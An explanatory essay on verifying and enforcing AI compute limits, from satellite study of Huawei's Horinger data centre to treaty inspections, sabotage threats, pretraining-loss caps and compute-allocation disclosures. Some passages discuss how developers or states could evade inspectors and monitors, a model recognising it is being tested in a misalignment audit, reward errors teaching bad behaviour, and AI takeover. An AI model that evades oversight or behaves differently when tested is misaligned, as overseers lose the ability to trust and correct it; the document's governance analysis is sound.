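Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied it for Epoch AI using commercial satellite images and public documents. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the North zone have few cooling towers, so they are unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. The other two zones contain four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts of computing hardware.

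Cottier and Bye could tell from images which buildings were running. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower, and in another the fans have coloured "ghosts", which indicate that they were turning. Three of the four buildings were operating by August 2026.

Cottier and Bye couldn't see the chips, so they assumed that each building holds whatever Huawei was selling about four months before the building opened. That gives about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, and together the chips are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

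The images don't show what the chips are computing. Huawei's documents describe servers designed mainly for training and running large models, and the campus probably has many kinds of users. The chips could be training one enormous model or answering millions of customers' questions. Baker, Kulp and colleagues call going from locating a data centre to determining its use "a large leap" in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

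Outsiders also get far more warning about the site than about anything that happens inside it. According to the dated log in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, workers began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building was running 20 months later. A training run there could be over in hours or weeks:

| Size of run (FLOP) | Time at 81,000 H100-equivalents | Time across the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
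| 10^24 | 9 hours | 5 to 19 hours |
| 10^25 | 3.6 days | 2 to 8 days |
| 10^26 | 36 days | 21 to 80 days |

These times assume that Huawei's chips train as efficiently as the H100s that trained Llama. Huawei's may be less efficient, so training could take longer. Even so, a foreign government that objected to a run of 10^26 FLOP would have only weeks to discover it, work out what it was and make Huawei stop. Economic pressure that takes a year to work could affect later buildings, but not the run.

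### Export controls and the chips China already has

Export controls limit the supply of chips long before a run begins, and they don't require China's cooperation. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips since October 2022, and it also restricts sales of the machines that make them.

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei is on course to produce about a twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as Chinese factories expand. But it expects Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much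 compute as Nvidia.

Estimates of how many AI chips China could make differ widely. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* claims that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output, which implies a much wider gap than Somala and Bye's estimate. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic, calculating that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. Those dies would still need memory, so this figure is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

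These comparisons measure who is ahead, but whether China can carry out a particular run depends on how many chips it has. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, according to Cottier and Bye. They equal about 690,000 H100s, some 60 times the 11,000 that a nine-month run of 10^26 FLOP requires. Most are presumably being used for other work. Even so, export controls can no longer prevent a run of that size, though they can make much larger ones slower and more expensive.

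Smuggling adds to the total. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. These chips are especially useful for a hidden project because, as Barnett notes, they may not appear in the sales records that investigators would normally follow. If a state gathered 100,000 of them at undetected sites, it could perform about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in nine months. If a dangerous model took 10^26 FLOP to train, the safety margin would be about 0.1.

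Chinese companies can also rent chips they aren't allowed to buy. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that remote access has no customer caps, even for Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much China rents, apparently not even the US government. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs "know your customer" rules to find out. Rented chips would then be the easiest to control, since the cloud company can cut off a customer mid-run.

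Dependence on foreign chips may be falling. China AI Dispatch's *The Harder Half* reports that Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it no longer needs imported chips for pretraining at the frontier's scale. Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. Outsiders have to investigate the run even though Meituan announced it, and they would have much less evidence if it had not.

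The controls also depend on American policy staying the same. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. Washington couldn't take those chips back if it later stopped sales. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that the controls themselves provide no way to check who uses a chip after it is sold, or to catch diversion through third countries.

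The main advantage of export controls is that they affect even a state that refuses inspection. But they are poorly targeted. A government short of chips will probably supply its military and secret projects first, so the shortage falls mostly on companies and universities whose work raised no concern.

### An agreement with inspectors

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to prevent superintelligent AI until people know how to build it safely. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers could use only methods on an approved list. Models that existed before the agreement could receive at most 10^23 FLOP of further training.

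The prohibition is strict enough that it would have banned the training of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the limit low so that algorithms could improve somewhat before a run below it became dangerous.

Any connected group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. They would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP at full rated speed, or about five years at the rate achieved in Llama's training. Owners could keep larger clusters under monitoring and continue running existing models on them.

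Governments would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the rest could take two years. Satellites help mostly with large sites, so inspectors would rely on sales records, informants and black-market investigations to find small ones. They might also visit every aluminium smelter, because a smelter uses enough electricity to hide a data centre's consumption.

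A country that suspected an undeclared site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of approval. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. But approval would require a consensus of the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The procedure therefore looks much weaker against these two countries, which are the most likely to have a dangerous project, than against any other.

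The 24 hours also matter because a site like Horinger could pass 10^24 FLOP in nine hours. For large clusters, the agreement therefore depends on inspectors and monitoring equipment already being in place when somebody decides to cheat.

### What the inspectors would have to establish

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four claims that a government would need to check about its rival:

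- The models and outputs it has declared really came from the training it describes.
- Those models have the properties the rules require, such as acceptable results on safety tests.
- The declared work accounts for everything its known data centres did.
- It has no hidden data centres, or scattered collections of chips, big enough to break the rules.

A cheat will go for whichever check is weakest. Finding Horinger on a satellite image helps only with the last one, and Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to six stronger sources of evidence:

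| Source of evidence | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of what they run | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Taps on network cables | Devices compare data passing between chips with the declared work | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Inspectors check that declared work adds up to the total expected | Unsolved technical problems |
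| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers expose a violation | People can lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Hard for other countries to verify |

The methods that rely on people are available now. Baker and colleagues think each of the six methods could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, but they expect that cheats will be able to evade the technical ones until research advances substantially. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that built-in chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. If the compute requirement falls by two-thirds each year, it would drop by a factor of 420 to 6,600 in that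 time, which could use up most or all of the safety margin the chips were supposed to protect.

The two proposals also differ in scale. Baker and colleagues design their checks for thousands of chips running for several months. Two thousand H100s would perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP in three months, six times the limit that Scher and colleagues want. Enforcing that limit would take more precise checks at many more places.

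Governments that don't trust any of this equipment have a crude alternative. Barnett suggests they could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Inspectors can verify that much more easily than what a running chip is doing, but everyone would lose the use of the models those chips had been running.

### Military sites and secret projects

Some of the chips will be in military and intelligence data centres, where no government wants foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues would allow less invasive checks there, as long as other countries still got evidence that no forbidden training was happening. They accept that this might look unfair and weaken support for the agreement. Barnett points out that even an honest government has the problem of proving to a rival that its military sites contain nothing forbidden.

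The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent when they agreed, despite deep distrust, to invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept anything similar for AI today, but might if they came to see the alternative as a race to catastrophe.

Other governments can learn something from an outright refusal to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can count such a refusal as a violation in itself, and that nuclear inspectors already presume the worst in these cases. Other countries would still have to decide how to respond. In the nuclear system, the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly refers apparent violations to governments through the UN Security Council. Baker and colleagues leave enforcement out of their study, except where the same device could both monitor a chip and block forbidden work.

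A secret state project is harder to stop, because there is no open refusal for others to react to. A thousand hidden H100s would pass the 10^24 limit in about 29 days, and Scher and colleagues rate satellites as only somewhat useful for finding a cluster of that size. They have more hope that a project's staff would reveal it. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so rivals might notice if some of them disappeared into a government programme. The draft agreement also offers whistleblowers and their families asylum. This is a sensible way to exploit a weakness of secret projects, but nobody knows how well it would work in a country that watches its scientists closely.

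The success rate of nuclear controls is the least reassuring part of the comparison with AI. Scher and colleagues credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down, yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons without signing it, and North Korea after leaving it. The world has survived these four exceptions, but Scher and colleagues consider even one superintelligence comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange, so an agreement modelled on the treaty would have to work better than the treaty did. Its inspectors would also have less experience than nuclear inspectors, who have had decades to refine their methods.

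### Threatening to sabotage the run

Some people would rely on threats instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres if necessary. Knowing this, each state would hold back, even without a treaty or inspectors.

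Barnett and Scher agree that such threats could slow AI development, perhaps without anyone carrying them out, but they doubt the situation would be stable. It lasts only while states can see and damage one another's projects. States can probably do both as long as frontier training takes many thousands of chips. A more efficient training method would weaken the threat, just as it would weaken a compute limit.

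The threat also requires a project to be secure enough to stop terrorists from stealing its models, but open enough for rival states to spy on it and sabotage it. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in this scenario and medium if governments continue to regulate AI lightly.

Deciding whether to attack a site such as Horinger would be hard. Suppose American intelligence suspected that the site was training a dangerous model. It would look much the same from above if it were serving ordinary customers. The president would have to risk bombing a harmless data centre in a nuclear-armed country or wait for better evidence while the run continued. Once the run ended, destroying the building might achieve little, because the model could already have been copied elsewhere.

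Sabotage and bombing have a mixed historical record. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. In June 2025 both countries bombed Iranian nuclear facilities, so the sabotage had evidently not ended the programme. Scher and colleagues also mention the bombing of Iraq in 1998, after it failed to comply with weapons inspections. Unlike the United States and China, neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

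The agreement Scher and colleagues propose allows force only as a last resort. A member country could use cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy hardware if it had credible evidence of a forbidden project. It would have to state its purpose publicly and stop once the danger had passed. The other members would agree in advance not to treat the attack as aggression. This might reduce the risk of escalation between members, but countries that hadn't signed would not be bound by that promise.

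Refusing inspection doesn't protect a state from sabotage, and might invite it. Keeping chips at a military base makes an attack much more likely to start a war. A secret project is safe from sabotage while it stays secret, so a government that fears sabotage has a good reason to hide its chips and spread them out. Leaders may also become too afraid to act, although Barnett argues that a government worried enough to restrain its own AI companies would probably be worried enough to act against someone else's.

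### When the company is at home

A government has far more power over a company on its own territory than over one abroad. It can send inspectors and obtain court orders, and in an extreme case it could cut off the electricity. Whether it may do any of this to stop a training run depends on the law.

Seeing a training run currently doesn't allow anyone to stop it in most cases, at least in advance, because no existing compute threshold requires a developer to wait for permission. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on what developers report, with no independent technical way to check it.

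After the attack on Hugging Face, which California said fell outside its reporting law, state officials recommended creating a power to order an emergency shutdown.

Legislators could fix this. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes with compensation, to move chips into monitored facilities. AI chips wouldn't need a wholly new kind of law. After ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States passed a law in 1998 that made private companies comply with it.

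Political will is a bigger obstacle. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint and the public to resist it as people come to depend on AI at work and at home. Investors have also paid for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Baker and colleagues report that lawmakers in each country have backed away from stricter proposals for fear of falling behind the other.

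A government in this position can see the run and has the physical power to stop it, but may still let it continue. Better monitoring of its own companies won't change that, though it might stop the run if it learned that its rival was further behind than the companies had claimed, or was willing to stop as well.

### What visibility is worth without control

Several of these authors think visibility is useful long before anyone can enforce a limit. Barnett recommends that the United States and China tell each other where their major data centres are and what their internal models can do. This would help each country judge how close the other was to something dangerous, and the habit of sharing information would make a later inspection agreement easier to negotiate.

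The Horinger study suggests how this could work. It reports how far Horinger trails the largest American site, and that a broad search found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. An American official who knew this would have less reason to believe that any delay would give China the lead. The same figures could also persuade the official to press the advantage, so information doesn't always favour restraint. But two governments that each imagine the worst about the other are unlikely to agree on anything.

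Visibility also gives governments time to respond. Only one new building was under construction at Horinger in August 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to start operating in about February 2028. Other governments therefore have more than a year to decide how much the extra capacity worries them and what they would offer in exchange for inspecting it. At home, early notice of a dangerous model would let officials warn hospitals and power companies before its release, even if they had no legal power to block the release. Barnett warns that without such notice, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

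### How to tell whether the leverage is real

Governments could test much of this before a crisis. A regulator could hold a drill in which it orders a domestic company to halt a large declared run and measures how long the company takes to comply. If halting took three days at a site the size of Horinger, the order would come soon enough to interrupt a run of 10^26 FLOP but far too late for one of 10^24.

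Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and red teaming, in which experts try to defeat a system so that its designers can fix it. The most informative version would give a team the resources of a state and several thousand chips, and ask it to hide a forbidden run from inspectors using the proposed taps and sensors. The case for this equipment is still mostly theoretical, but if inspectors repeatedly caught such teams, a government would have some reason to trust it.

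The most convincing sign between rivals would be access to a site that a government would rather keep closed. If China let American inspectors confirm that the chips at one military data centre were off, and the United States did the same in return, that would be more convincing than any number of joint statements.

If China accepted inspections in exchange for chips, that would show that export controls work as leverage. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which reliable checks on how buyers use exported chips would replace some of today's bans on whole countries. If China refused a generous offer because its own chips were good enough, the controls would have lost most of their leverage, even if Huawei remained far behind Nvidia.

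## What could be watched besides training compute

A government that can halt a training run still has to decide which one to halt, and McCandlish's disclosure about Claude suggests that a run's size is becoming a worse guide. In late 2026, AI companies and outside researchers proposed measuring other things, such as how well a raw model predicts text, how a company allocates its chips, and how much of the company's research is already done by AI.

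### A limit on how well models predict text

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes using pretraining loss to compare developers. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the lower the probability it gave the token that came next, the higher its loss. OpenAI reports the average loss as log-perplexity. If it uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4o's figure of 0.904 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra's figure of 0.761 means about 47%.

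*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a proposal that developers agree on a loss none of them would go below until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss (log-perplexity) of about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. One possible condition for going below the limit is a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

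OpenAI also published the log-perplexity of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's best unreleased model was at 0.732 in November. At the recent rate, the company would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after November and 0.68 after four months, so developers would have little time to agree on a limit in that range.

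A compute limit may miss a new model that reaches the same loss as earlier ones with a tenth of the compute, but a loss limit still covers it. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins.

Comparing models from different companies is harder, because each company splits text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 200 on the same 1,000-character passage. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 400, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.5. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead gives 0.2 for both models, as long as an auditor tests them on the same text.

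The sudden bend in OpenAI's curve might also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact. He also notes that the curve hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, though OpenAI's models improved a great deal in that time.

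### Anthropic's curve and Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives many of the figures, along with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Developer | Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
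| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic | Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units.

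Kaplan mainly objects that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. The capability score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which scores 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". This is a good reason not to use loss alone, but Pachocki proposed combining it with other measurements.

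Kaplan also thinks a loss limit would be easy to game. A developer could change how it finishes pretraining, or add a second training objective, and get a higher loss without weakening the finished model. The developer would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't pay for a low loss. To lower its capability score, however, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

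Loss can be misleading even if nobody games it. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a model with lower perplexity isn't always more accurate. Suppose two models answer a set of two-choice questions. The first always gives the right answer a probability of 60%, so it is always correct, and its average loss is 0.51. The second gives the right answer a probability of 99% on nine questions out of ten and 10% on the tenth. Its average loss is 0.24, but it gets a tenth of the questions wrong.

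Finally, Kaplan worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller raw models and heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can teach the model bad behaviour. Kaplan compares four models that went through post-training together. In an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67 (lower is better).

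Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. Better raw models may also be dangerous, since OpenAI finds that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan still thinks capping only pretraining would be riskier.

### Good, but not the best available

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, analysed a simple version of Pachocki's proposal, in which companies would not train models below the current lowest loss for the next few months. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) conclude that this would help, but less than other ways of slowing AI development.

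They give an extreme example of gaming perplexity. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones, they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. It might also be unclear what counts as cheating, for instance if a company changed its training objective for good technical reasons.

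Larsen and colleagues worry more about overhang because unused pretraining methods would accumulate, as they would during a pause on large runs, and a rival could steal them. They also find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's raw models into a superhuman AI researcher. They therefore want to limit research on pretraining methods as well.

### How a company divides its chips

A company can shrink its largest training run and still need at least as many chips overall. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26 FLOP, even if nothing restrained its research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it.

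Spending could also be watched. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A company buying that much computing power would be hard to overlook, even if each of its training runs were small.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report what they use their chips for and let outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing the declared work, and that the company has no others. Lifland thinks almost any plan for slowing AI needs this, because a company could otherwise use unmonitored chips to break the rules.

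Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, add a cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, which includes training new models. Their example shows a company's disclosure before and after it shifts compute away from that research:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% | 1% |
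| Safety and other research that doesn't improve capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

These aren't any real company's figures. In the "before" column, research that doesn't improve capabilities takes about 6% of all research compute. That is close to Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

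Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They say this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the year to set up something more durable. They wrote the proposal quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

The cap would slow research without ruling out any particular model. Anthropic was using 1.19 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. At the rate achieved in Llama's training, 64% of them could perform about 96 runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year, and 15% could still perform 22.

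Unlike a ban on large training runs, a cap on research compute also slows the discovery of better algorithms, so fewer of them build up unused. But the cap creates a different overhang, because a company that left the agreement could immediately move its chips back to research.

### Checking the disclosure

A log would record every job on the company's chips, including its owner, the chip type, the hours used, and the code and data or the model involved. AI systems and people would sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. Every two weeks, the company might publish the totals and describe about 30 projects outside capabilities research, picked at random in proportion to the compute they used.

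Suppose a company disguises capabilities research as safety work, and this research uses 10% of the compute from which the auditor draws the sample. The chance that all 30 picks miss it is 0.9^30, or 4%. If the research uses only 1%, a single sample misses it 74% of the time, but a year of fortnightly samples would almost certainly include it. Someone would still have to recognise it from the company's own description.

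In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the full version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that the basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. Executives might lie, or staff might conspire without their knowledge. A company could also do research on chips it rents elsewhere, or put borderline projects in the more convenient category. Dean and Larsen think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat.

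An error of 6% would be acceptable for measuring the overall pace of research, but it is large compared with a single training run. If the 6% is a share of the company's total compute, it equals about 71,000 H100-equivalents for a company of Anthropic's size, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 40 days.

An earlier plan from the same group avoids some of the sorting. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety, leaving 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Auditors wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research, because a company would gain little from secretly using that share to improve its models if competitors could read the results.

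### Measuring capability and research speed

Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and also track the capabilities of finished models, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

A capability score reflects reinforcement learning and distillation as well as pretraining, and anyone with access to a model can measure its score. But outsiders don't have access to unreleased models. In November, Anthropic's best internal model scored 6.9 points higher than its best released model, Fable 5.2. That gap is bigger than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, so tests of public models would have understated what Anthropic's best model could do.

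On 17 September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out ways to track how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and where compute goes. The company called compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

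IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how the research measure works. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and grouped them into 542 categories, some broader than others. Claude then examined how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was on a six-level scale. At the highest level, AI works with no human involvement, and at the next level down, it does most of the task from general instructions under human supervision.

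By Claude's own rating, based on records that outsiders can't read, it led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February. None of the work was fully autonomous. The rating also doesn't measure the speed of research. AI could lead most of the work without making research much faster if people or experiments were still the bottleneck.

People see little of this activity. Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer.

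Dario Amodei has also suggested that developers wait a set number of days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Lifland writes that to verify the delay, auditors would need to know that none of the company's internal jobs were running the model and that staff weren't using it through an outside service.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone independent has to check these figures. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting embedded evaluators, according to 机器之心. These are outsiders who have access similar to an employee's and can test models before release. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access to internal systems and data comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of research led by AI.

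For its study of research speed at Anthropic, METR saw internal data that no satellite or sales record could have revealed. Anthropic could redact any non-public information and redacted heavily, but METR was free to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists but can't assess it themselves.

METR takes no payment for this work, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR was also at Anthropic by invitation, which the company can decide not to renew.

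### What works on a developer that refuses

None of these measures would work well on a developer that refused to cooperate:

| Measure | What a full check needs | What outsiders can learn without help |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one training run | Job records from the developer or its cloud company | A rough upper limit, from the number of chips |
| Pretraining loss | The raw model | Nothing, unless the developer publishes the raw model |
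| Share of compute spent on research | Logs of every job, and a complete list of chips | The rough total, but not how the company divides it |
| Capability | The best internal model | Scores of released models |
| Share of research led by AI | Internal documents and staff interviews | Almost nothing |

A company's refusal to admit auditors matters less if the company is domestic, because legislators could require it to let them in. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could already make American companies slow down, with little preparation. They expect this to slow Chinese developers too, because the American models available to distil would be weaker and there would be fewer new algorithms to steal. But if a Chinese company refused to let auditors in, the US government would have to rely on satellites, chip sales data and spies.

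Secret projects are even harder to monitor, and none of the new measures makes them easier to find. If someone hides a cluster of 16 H100s, auditors have no disclosure to check, and nobody can measure the loss of a model they don't know about.

Even auditors inside a cooperative company need outside information to verify how many chips it has. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Anthropic's compute in December 2025 ran from 0.84 to 1.72 million H100-equivalents. If the true figure was the central estimate of 1.19 million and Anthropic had declared only 840,000, outside estimates could not have disproved the declaration. The undeclared 350,000 H100-equivalents could do a 10^26 FLOP run in about eight days. A registry of chips would remove much of this uncertainty.
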